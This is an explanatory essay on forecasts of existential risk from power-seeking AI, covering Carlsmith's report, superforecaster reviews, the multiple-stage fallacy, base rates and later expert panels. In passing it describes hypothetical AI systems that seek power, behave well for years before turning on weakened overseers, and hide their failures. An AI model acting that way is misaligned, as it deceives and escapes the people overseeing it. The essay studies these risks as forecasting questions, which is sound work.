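Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review the report and make their own predictions. According to Carlsmith's collection *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, 21 superforecasters took part. They answered separately in September 2022 and then discussed the questions as a team, and some other superforecasters joined the discussion. The table gives the medians after a last round of changes in May 2023.

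The superforecasters' medians for the first three premises imply a 42% chance that people will be able and eager to build APS systems and that safe ones will be much harder to build, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their medians also imply a 10% chance that AI systems will seek power and do at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below his 14%. These figures are rough, because they come from multiplying medians and perhaps no single forecaster held all these views. Still, the superforecasters don't seem to have dismissed the whole argument.

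Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about whether the damage would then grow until nearly everyone had lost power. Carlsmith put the chance at 40% and the superforecasters put it at 5%, which accounts for a factor of eight in the gap between their results. The superforecasters' shorter timelines narrowed that gap. Someone who thinks progress in AI has already settled the first two premises can drop them, which raises Carlsmith's result to about 10% and the superforecasters' to only 0.3%.

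Arguments from the 2023 follow-up study help explain how someone could accept that AI might cause a trillion dollars of damage and still think disempowerment very unlikely. Hank, a skeptic quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues, expected people to shut AI down if it kept causing more harm. Stella, from the concerned group, pointed out that most stories of an AI wiping out humanity assume it is much smarter than every other agent, including other AIs. If progress is gradual, many AI systems of similar ability may have an interest in stopping any one of them from taking over.

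Carlsmith worries that the conditions behind the first disaster would remain, because safe systems would still be hard to build and careful developers would still be falling behind careless ones. He doesn't assume that one system suddenly pulls ahead of the rest. A misaligned system might also behave well for years after release and start seeking power only once other failures had weakened the people who could stop it. This makes recovery harder than it is after an ordinary industrial accident, but how much harder is a matter of judgment. Both 5% and 40% are guesses, because nobody has been in this situation.

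The last premise is mostly a question of ethics. A person could expect AI systems to take over and still think the resulting future might be good, and a record of accurate forecasts doesn't make someone an authority on that question. If the superforecasters had used Carlsmith's 95% for this premise, multiplying their probabilities would have given 0.5%, still about a tenth of his result.

Asked for an overall probability, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%, about five times the product of their medians. The 1% is also higher than the 0.38% superforecasters gave for extinction from AI by 2100 in the 2022 tournament, but extinction is a much narrower outcome.

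Other reviewers gave very different estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad put the probability of catastrophe at 0.00002%. He gave a 0.1% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build and a 0.5% chance that power-seeking would go on to disempower humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo's answers were 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%, which multiply to 44%, and his overall estimate was 65%. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, gave more than 77%. Kokotajlo and Soares reached such high numbers because they were more confident in the steps, especially the later ones, not because they added a mechanism that Carlsmith had left out.

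### What has to go wrong, and what has to go right

An event is conjunctive if it requires all of several things to happen, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. Any conjunctive account of catastrophe is also a disjunctive account of survival, because if catastrophe requires six steps, the failure of any one prevents it.

Teshi, a concerned participant in the 2023 study, thought much of the disagreement came from which outcome each side treats as the default. In Teshi's account, skeptics use "default-success" reasoning. They ask what would have to go wrong for humans to go extinct, multiply the probabilities and get a low number. Concerned people use "default-failure" reasoning, which multiplies the probabilities of everything that would have to go right for humans to survive and so gives a low number for survival. Flint, a skeptic, wrote that at each step "we would need to have some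 of the worst possible outcomes." Wesley, a concerned participant, saw many ways the future could go but thought "very few of them leave humans alive."

The choice matters a great deal when people are unsure about the steps. Suppose there are six, all with the same probability.

| Probability of each step | Catastrophe, if it needs all six steps | Catastrophe, if survival needs all six steps |
|---|---|---|
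| 80% | 26% | 74% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 30% | 0.07% | 99.93% |

A forecaster who knows nothing about any of the six steps, and so answers 50% for each, will put the chance of catastrophe at 1.6% if the list gives steps that must all happen for catastrophe, or 98.4% if it gives steps that must all happen to avoid it. Both results come from how the list is set up, not from any knowledge of AI.

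This can't happen to someone who keeps the probabilities consistent. Carlsmith rewrote his argument as six ways in which things might turn out fine and got a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, which matches his original 5% chance that it happens. He also tried three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this did much to rule out bias, since he already knew the answer he had to match. The rewriting also kept the basic structure, in which a single failed premise is enough for safety. Soares wanted to reverse that structure, so that survival required many things to go right.

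Neither list is correct for every part of the problem. Some steps are necessary, since AI can't overpower humanity if nobody builds a capable enough system. But a necessary step can happen in many ways. The premise about a trillion dollars of damage requires only that some of the systems people release seek power. With 100 independent releases, each carrying a 1% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one is 63%. A skeptic who pictures one release and a concerned person who pictures all of them can agree about the 1% and still disagree about whether this step is likely.

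Disempowerment may work the other way, because if people get several chances to stop a dangerous system, all of them have to fail. Much of the eightfold gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters' could arise at this stage, if the superforecasters expect many chances to recover and Carlsmith expects many systems that people have to contain.

### Does splitting a claim into stages lower the answer?

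Yudkowsky argues that arguments with many stages tend to produce numbers that are too low, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast for the Republican presidential nomination, which Donald Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that he had about a 2% chance of being nominated.

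Three mistakes could produce a number that is too low. People may list a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. They may prefer moderate probabilities, so that every extra stage lowers the estimate even if it was almost certain to succeed. Or they may forget how much they would have learned by the later stages. If Trump had won the early contests, he would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver thought, and his chances at each remaining stage would have been better than even.

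An example shows how large this last effect can be. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each of six stages, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the race, the chance of passing any given stage is 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But a strong candidate will pass all six 53% of the time, and a weak one almost never will, so the correct answer is about 27%. The 50% figure is right for each stage taken alone, but too low for the later stages once we assume that the candidate has passed the earlier ones.

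The same could be true of AI. If capable systems turn out to be very hard to control, accidents, failed repairs and eventual loss of control all become more likely. Carlsmith's probabilities are supposed to account for this because each assumes the earlier premises are true. But it's difficult to imagine a world in which four alarming things have already happened and then accurately judge the probability of a fifth.

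By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky estimates that this meant roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. He thinks a forecaster who had suggested such numbers without a market's support would have sounded overconfident. He writes that anyone who refuses to use high probabilities can "drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero" by splitting it into more and more stages.

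The Trump example shows how a staged forecast can go wrong, but not how often. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and people remember a famous miss better than the many correct forecasts that an unlikely candidate would lose. Estimating the average error would require many staged forecasts and their outcomes.

Yudkowsky's worst example was an estimate by Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) agreed that people could misuse the method but defended breaking an estimate into stages. The multiplication is valid, because the probability that several things all happen equals the product of their probabilities, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier things happened. An objector therefore has to point to a stage that isn't necessary or a probability that is too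 low.

Carlsmith similarly replies that flaws in one method of estimation don't show that another is better, and that someone who gives a single overall number may not notice how many things it depends on. Tversky and Kahneman found evidence of this in 1974, when they reported that people tend to overestimate the chance that every step of a sequence will succeed. This error also underlies the planning fallacy. It can inflate people's estimates for a vivid story of AI takeover as easily as for a plan to keep AI safe, and splitting either into steps is a sensible way to correct for it.

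The superforecasters' answers are some evidence on whether splitting the question into stages lowered their estimates. Good Judgment asked them whether the product of their six answers differed from the probability they would have given directly. In the first round, a little over half of the 21 gave an overall figure that roughly matched their product, so many had probably just multiplied. Two of those classed as AI experts gave overall figures much higher than their products. One gave 15% when the product was 0.4%, and the other gave 5% when the product was 0.007%, a difference of about 700 times. Either splitting the question had made these two products far too low, or the overall figures included catastrophes that didn't fit the premises.

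For most of the group, though, any such bias is too small to explain the whole disagreement with people like Soares. Even the superforecasters' overall median of 1% is far below 77%. They also estimated the risk in fewer steps, giving a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is higher than 1% but covers 130 more years.

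### Putting a number on distrust

A skeptic can also doubt the argument as a whole without disputing any particular step. Carlsmith shared some of this doubt. He wrote that his scenario seemed like "a very specific way things could go," and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being worried about it.

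A simple formula shows how much such distrust should lower an estimate:

p = w × m + (1 − w) × b

Here m is the probability the argument gives if it is right, b is the base rate the forecaster would otherwise use, w is the trust placed in the argument, from 0 to 1, and p is the final estimate. The calculation matches Kahneman and Tversky's correction for intuitive predictions, with trust in place of the correlation r. Suppose m is 25%, the concerned group's starting median in 2023, and b is 0.1%, the cautious end of the range for a century based on humanity's survival record.

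| Trust in the argument | Final estimate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13% |
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.35% |
| 0.08% | 0.12% |

Someone who thinks the argument is probably wrong, and trusts it only 10%, should still put the risk at 2.6%. To reach the skeptics' final median of 0.12%, trust has to fall to about 0.08%, or one in 1,250. Even if the base rate b is zero, trust can't be above 0.48%, because beyond that w × m alone is more than 0.12%.

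Distrust that strong implies that out of 1,250 arguments that looked about as good as this one, only one would be right. The record of failed predictions about technology supports a good deal of doubt, and Stella was probably right that arguments with many untested steps are often wrong. But "often wrong" might mean nine times out of ten, and nobody has a record showing that such arguments fail 1,249 times out of 1,250.

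A skeptic could answer that trust has to be divided among the many incompatible theories people have proposed about the next century, which can't all have a 10% chance of being right. This is a good reason to give very little trust to a detailed story about one particular AI. It is less persuasive against Carlsmith's argument, which covers many such stories because it leaves open who builds the system, what goals it has and how it takes power.

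A skeptic can reach a very low estimate more naturally by rejecting some of the premises, which lowers m. If they think the argument would support only 1% even if its general approach is sound, then 10% trust and a base rate of 0.03% give 0.13%, almost exactly the skeptics' median of 0.12%. The skeptics in the 2023 study did reject particular steps. Dean, for example, argued that an AI short of superintelligence couldn't deceive people well and would be caught. Mild distrust can lower 25% to 2.6%, but reaching 0.12% takes either extreme distrust or specific objections to the argument's claims about how AI will behave.

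The formula can also discount the same argument twice. Carlsmith says he tried to include his general doubts in the six probabilities, so his 5% already reflects those doubts rather than assuming the argument is right. The concerned participants probably did something similar. If one of them got to 25% by giving the argument about half weight, then m is nearer 50%, and to reach 0.12% a skeptic has to trust the argument even less than the table shows.

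### Arguments for safety can be wrong too

The formula applies equally to arguments that catastrophe is very unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a safety report that puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. The report's authors might have made a mistake, so their figure is really the chance of disaster if their argument is sound. The reader needs to add the chance of disaster if it isn't:

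P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall probability of the disaster is then just over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. This probability is a thousand times the figure in the report.

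A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Even well-tested science can fail, as when a 1954 nuclear test expected to yield four to eight megatons yielded 15 because its designers had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

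Their main case is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. An influential analysis put the chance that one collider would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong. The analysis did contain an error, which two researchers pointed out after the collider had been running for five years. It had ignored a selection effect, namely that nobody could observe a universe in which such accidents had already destroyed their planet.

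The corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. A flaw in an argument for safety is therefore a reason to be less certain, but it doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to courts, and mentions a physicist who spoke of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a later collider. A judge would learn very little from such a number, because the chance of a mistake in the physics is so much greater.

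Estimates of AI risk rest on much weaker foundations than particle physics. Suppose a skeptic's reasons give a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, but the skeptic accepts a 5% chance that those reasons are badly flawed and a 10% risk if they are. The overall estimate should then be about 0.6%, six times as high. The skeptic in the 2023 study who began at one in a hundred million and ended at one in a million made a correction of this kind, though probably too small a one. Even with only a 1% chance that the skeptic's reasons are badly flawed, an estimate of one in a million implies that the risk if they are is at most one in ten thousand.

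Ord and colleagues point out that very high estimates have to come down for the same reason. But the change is much smaller in proportion. If someone who puts the risk at 77% allows a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and would put the risk at 5% if it were, their estimate falls to 63%. Estimates around 5% or 10% may barely move, because a flaw could have made them too high or too low.

One objection is that this reasoning seems to make every harmless act look dangerous, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has a plausible account of how it would, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world. But people have given detailed accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. A skeptic can dismiss these as no more plausible than a pencil ending the world, but has to explain why.

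A skeptic can also reach a low number by having several independent reasons for it. A safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that if they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if they could lose it, the survival of dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter. Each argument covers the possibility that the previous one is wrong. If a skeptic about AI has three independent reasons for thinking catastrophe almost impossible, and each has a 20% chance of being flawed, all three will fail only 0.8% of the time. If the risk of catastrophe is then 10%, the total risk is 0.08%, about as low as most of the skeptics went.

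The skeptics expected AI to spread slowly, people to respond to early accidents and human survivors to be very hard to kill. These reasons may not be independent, because an AI far more capable than people could weaken all three at once by speeding up its own development, hiding its failures and finding ways to kill that nobody had thought of. If the three reasons always fail together, the chance of all of them failing is still 20%, and the same calculation gives 2%.

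## Have forecasters who rely on base rates been more accurate about AI?

On the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave much lower probabilities than experts did to the outcomes that occurred. On other subjects, people who start from base rates have tended to be more accurate, and experiments on world politics give some support for this. A forecaster who stays close to the base rate can defend a low estimate of AI catastrophe without settling how AI works, and the record on other subjects is perhaps a reason to give such estimates more trust.

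### An hour of training

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that the country had weapons of mass destruction, but it had none. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, point out that the agencies' assessments never discussed how common such weapons were. Three of 18 countries in the Middle East, or about 17%, had them. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so an analyst would have had good reason to estimate a probability well above 17%. Still, starting from 17% might have made someone ask how strong the evidence was.

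Chang and colleagues tested whether people can learn this habit. Over four years of IARPA's tournaments, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course that took less than an hour and others to no training. The course taught them to find a reference class and use its base rate. It also taught them to average several estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases.

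The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% on every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. In the first year, untrained forecasters averaged 0.42 and trained ones 0.38, a 10% improvement. The improvements in the next three years were 12%, 6% and 7%.

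These results are good for an hour's work but small in absolute terms. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave 54% to the outcome that occurred would score about 0.42, and one who always gave 56% would score about 0.38.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from base rates. In the first year, a third group took a different course that taught them to question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and imagine the best and worst cases. This approach is much closer to the inside view, yet the group improved by 11%, as much as the group that learned about base rates. Trained forecasters also revised their forecasts more often, and in two of the four years this explained part of their advantage.

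In the fourth year, trained forecasters could check boxes to show which of ten principles they had used in explaining a forecast. They checked the box for comparison classes in 580 of 6,714 explanations, or about 9%. Those forecasts had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 when they checked no box. The difference is large, but forecasters chose which questions to answer and when to use a comparison class, so it may partly reflect which forecasters used the method and on which questions. Chang and colleagues designed the course to win a tournament and didn't try to isolate the effect of each principle.

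### What accurate forecasters write

Checked boxes are a poor record of how forecasters reasoned. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) looked at what forecasters had written. One question asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about what Kim Jong Un does when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017, which is a first step toward a base rate.

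Karvetski and colleagues trained a program to recognize explanations that used a comparison class. They gave it 100 pairs of explanations, each with one that used a comparison class and one that didn't, and it learned which words distinguished them. The program then gave every other explanation a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to use one. These scores had a correlation of 0.52 with human ratings, which is useful but far from perfect.

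In a 2019 tournament with 485 forecasters, those who used more comparison classes tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18. In the Good Judgment Project's data, which covered 1,948 yearly records of individual forecasters, the correlation was 0.32. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in accuracy associated with the use of comparison classes, about 3% in the tournament and 10% in the project. In the project's fourth year, the checked boxes had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the program's scores.

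Forecasters who weighed conflicting points of view in their explanations were also more accurate (correlations of 0.20 and 0.28), and this habit predicted accuracy about as well as using comparison classes did. Forecasters who wrote more did a little better too. Long explanations tended to score high on comparison classes, but those scores predicted accuracy significantly better than length did.

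The program probably counted some things that aren't strictly base rates. The words it relied on most included "year", "last", "average" and "highest". Someone extending a recent trend in gold prices might use all of these without asking how often similar cases had turned out a certain way.

One part of the study comes closer to testing cause and effect. In the project's fourth year, researchers told some forecasters that they would be judged on how well their explanations followed the training guidelines, the first of which was to use comparison classes. Their explanations contained slightly more comparison classes, but their accuracy rose by only about 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for working in a team. Pushing people to write about base rates doesn't seem to help much, although people who choose to do so are more accurate.

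Superforecasters' success or failure on AI questions can't be a clean test of base rates, because superforecasters use comparison classes only slightly more than other people do. In the study, among explanations of the same length, being a superforecaster added only 0.02 to the comparison-class score, the same as an hour of training or being on a team. A superforecaster who had the training and worked on a team would score only 0.06 higher than an untrained person working alone.

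Researchers could use a program like this to score the explanations from the 2022 tournament and see whether heavy users of base rates gave lower estimates than others in their group. They would first need to check it on AI questions, because it was trained on very different ones. In the 2019 tournament, 70% of the questions were about politics and international relations. Only 15 of 399 were about technology, including one on a telecommunications merger, and the average question was open for about three months.

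### The AI questions in the 2022 tournament

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported on the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by the middle of that year. Four of them were about how well AI systems would perform. Three of these covered performance on MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long passages). The fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for high-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

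These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, but the experts gave the four results probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they aren't independent. Treated as a single surprise, they are about three times more likely on the experts' view of AI than on the superforecasters'. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65. The results are therefore some reason to prefer the experts' view of how fast AI improves, though a much weaker one than four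 separate failures would be.

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have been around the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

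The superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI but matched them overall, partly because they did better on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology.

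Even the superforecasters were too optimistic about carbon removal by a factor of 32, so they weren't simply projecting the past, and they might have been more accurate if they had. The institute compared individual forecasters with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individuals beat neither. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

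This apparently strong result for caution depends on which questions were asked. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change will do well on both, but it would have failed to predict an Olympiad gold medal.

### Why the forecasts of AI were too low

The most likely explanation is that forecasters expected AI to keep improving at roughly its earlier pace, but the pace changed. This is consistent with the reasons forecasters wrote for low forecasts, which included decades of failed predictions about AI. The tournament also closed before ChatGPT appeared, when most of the record still came from much weaker systems.

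The Olympiad shows how a long record could have misled them. By the time the tournament closed, there had been 63 Olympiads and no AI had won gold at any of them. Three more would take place by the end of the summer of 2025. Laplace's rule can be extended from the next case to the next several:

chance that it happens at least once in the next k cases = k / (n + k + 1)

Here n is the number of past cases, and the event happened in none of them. With 63 past Olympiads and three to come, the rule gives 3/67, or 4.5%, which is between the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6%.

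Most of those 63 Olympiads provide no evidence about modern AI, since nobody in 1965 was trying to build a machine that could win one. Counting only the last five gives 3/9, or 33%. Five is an arbitrary number used for illustration, but both calculations use a base rate. The first goes wrong because it combines years when success was impossible with years when researchers were getting close.

Forecasters also had better historical evidence available, such as the Hypermind tournament, whose participants had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks. A forecaster who took that record seriously would have raised every benchmark forecast, which would also have been an outside view. The decades-long record of AI predictions supported lower forecasts, and low forecasters seem to have given it more weight.

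Reliance on base rates may not explain all of the error. The view that deep learning would soon reach its limits is an inside-view argument about how the technology works, and forecasters who believed it had a reason to expect slow progress whatever the record showed. The experts' average of 24.6% means that they also put most of their probability on outcomes that didn't happen, so reasoning mainly from mechanism, if that is what they did, didn't prevent a similar mistake.

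### From speed to danger

People who were wrong about how fast AI would improve may also be wrong about whether it will cause a catastrophe, but the one doesn't follow from the other. Suppose that catastrophe requires some advanced form of AI to exist first. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI arrives in time) × P(catastrophe, given that it arrives)

Faster progress raises the first term, but only up to 100%. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6%. If they became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their combined figure would rise from 2.4% to 6%. Certainty would make less difference to the skeptics in the 2023 study, whose median forecast already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100.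 Raising that to 100% would increase their 0.12% estimate of existential catastrophe only to about 0.13%.

The second term could rise as well, because faster progress would leave people less time to notice and fix problems. But a high score on a mathematics test doesn't mean that AI is widely used, and the skeptics could still be right that institutions adopt it slowly. The test scores also don't show what goals an AI system would have.

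Superforecasters may also tend to expect too little change in general, which would lower their estimates of catastrophe. The results for climate technology are evidence against such a general tendency, because there they expected too much change. But they could still underestimate change in fields that are speeding up, such as AI.

The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations so far are all close to zero, and none is statistically significant. Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of AI risk, and this result weakens the argument for giving their estimates more weight.

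The absence of a correlation is weak evidence because only 38 questions had answers, few of them were about AI, and the groups' scores were close together. Even if people with good judgment about the next three years also have good judgment about 2100, this sample might not have shown it.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Nobody has a tested record of forecasting AI over decades. The closest thing to one is a set of forecasts about nuclear weapons and national borders that Philip Tetlock collected from specialists and well-educated generalists in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

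For the nuclear questions, forecasters estimated how likely each of about 20 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. India, Pakistan and North Korea did so. Across both sets of forecasts, five of the 42 possible changes (12%) happened within 25 years.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with a rule that gave every country the base rate for the period. The rule had an unfair advantage because it used the true rate, which nobody could have known beforehand. Specialists in nuclear proliferation still beat the rule by 0.22 standard deviations and the generalists by 0.40. When specialists gave a change more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists, and their higher accuracy did not come from predicting change more often.

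One of the 1997 forecasters explained a set of accurate forecasts with an inside view, based on causes and knowledge of particular countries. The forecaster wrote that many states could build a nuclear bomb, but powerful forces deterred them. South Asia and North Korea were the places to worry about, because sanctions could not overcome nationalism there, and North Korea was five to ten years from a bomb. North Korea tested its first bomb nine years later.

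The rule was a very crude form of the outside view, though, because it gave Sweden and Pakistan the same chance of going nuclear. A sensible forecaster would start at 12% and then adjust up for Pakistan, which had an active weapons program, and down for Sweden, which had given one up. The result shows that knowing the details improves on a bare base rate, even 25 years ahead, but not that forecasters should ignore the base rate.

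Nine of 40 possible border changes took place. Specialists and generalists both beat the rule on these questions, but the specialists did no better than the generalists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed for a bomb is much better understood than the politics that break up countries. AI may involve both kinds of question. Experts can measure how quickly systems improve, and they were less surprised than superforecasters by the results of 2025. Forecasts of what a very capable system would try to do, and whether people could stop it, depend on theories that nobody has been able to test, so there is less reason to expect expertise to help with them.

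The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. The forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Estimates of 0.1% and 4% would both have rounded to zero, so even this record can't show whether people can tell one very small risk from another.

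Forecasts of nuclear war in the same study illustrate a problem that will affect any attempt to score forecasts of AI catastrophe. In 1997, the proliferation specialists gave nuclear war an average chance of 5% within ten years and 11% within 25. The others gave 13% and 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored 0.01 and the others 0.06 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated the scores for a hypothetical history with a nuclear war before 2007. The specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, reversing the ranking.

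Neither the true history nor the imaginary one shows what the risk was in 1997, and the same will be true of AI. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, and the AI experts' was 12%. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe is only 1.11 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second, so that outcome would hardly help anyone decide between them.

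Questions about the steps along the way can be more informative. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, that would favor the experts' view by a factor of nine, but it would mainly be evidence about how fast AI is advancing, and people who agree about that can still disagree about the danger.

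## Does the pattern appear in later panels, public debate and AI-made forecasts?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 and 2023 studies, now has a much larger group of forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts about AI every month. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. The experts aren't a random sample, but the institute sought a wider range of people than in 2022, when it advertised for those familiar with existential risk.

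The first LEAP surveys, in 2025, were mostly about AI progress and its effects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), superforecasters and experts differed little, though where they disagreed, experts tended to expect more progress. Computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy also had broadly similar views.

### A wider range of experts

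Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about catastrophe. It used nearly the same definition as the tournament, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel also considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for the scenarios, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their overall medians.

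| Median estimate of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the panel's experts gave less than half the probability that the tournament's experts had given. Their figure for 2100 is only 2.3 times the tournament superforecasters', whereas the tournament experts' was 5.6 times as high. AI had advanced faster than either group expected in 2022, so the drop probably occurred because the institute asked different people, not because experts had become less worried. This supports the suspicion that self-selection raised the experts' median in 2022.

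The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. Experts from a wider range of fields may know less about the arguments for AI risk, and Severin Field's 2025 survey linked low concern to unfamiliarity with safety concepts. The figure for 2030 also hardly fell, though only four and a half years remained, down from more than eight in 2022. The panel's experts therefore put the near-term risk per year at about one and a half times the tournament experts' estimate.

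The median expert's estimate for 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. So if two people reasoned like the median expert but were certain of opposite scenarios, their estimates would differ by a factor of five. The two groups in the 2023 study gave probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity that differed by a factor of 32, so they must have disagreed about much more than the next few years of progress.

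Experts on a narrower danger made a similar adjustment in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study of how large language models could affect biological risks. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Here too, the experts started with a baseline and raised it fivefold because of a causal argument.

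In their written reasons, the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed his report also disagreed most about whether people would contain the damage. The panel's median expert and median superforecaster agreed about one possible response, both giving a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

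They also disagreed about which catastrophes to blame on AI. Those who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI thought it was becoming so involved in every danger that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main dangers were substantial even without AI. So two people could expect the same wars and pandemics but give very different estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe.

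The institute's summary gives median estimates of catastrophe only for the experts, so it doesn't show whether the superforecasters' estimates have moved closer to theirs. It does give estimates for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters gave the highest estimate, 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

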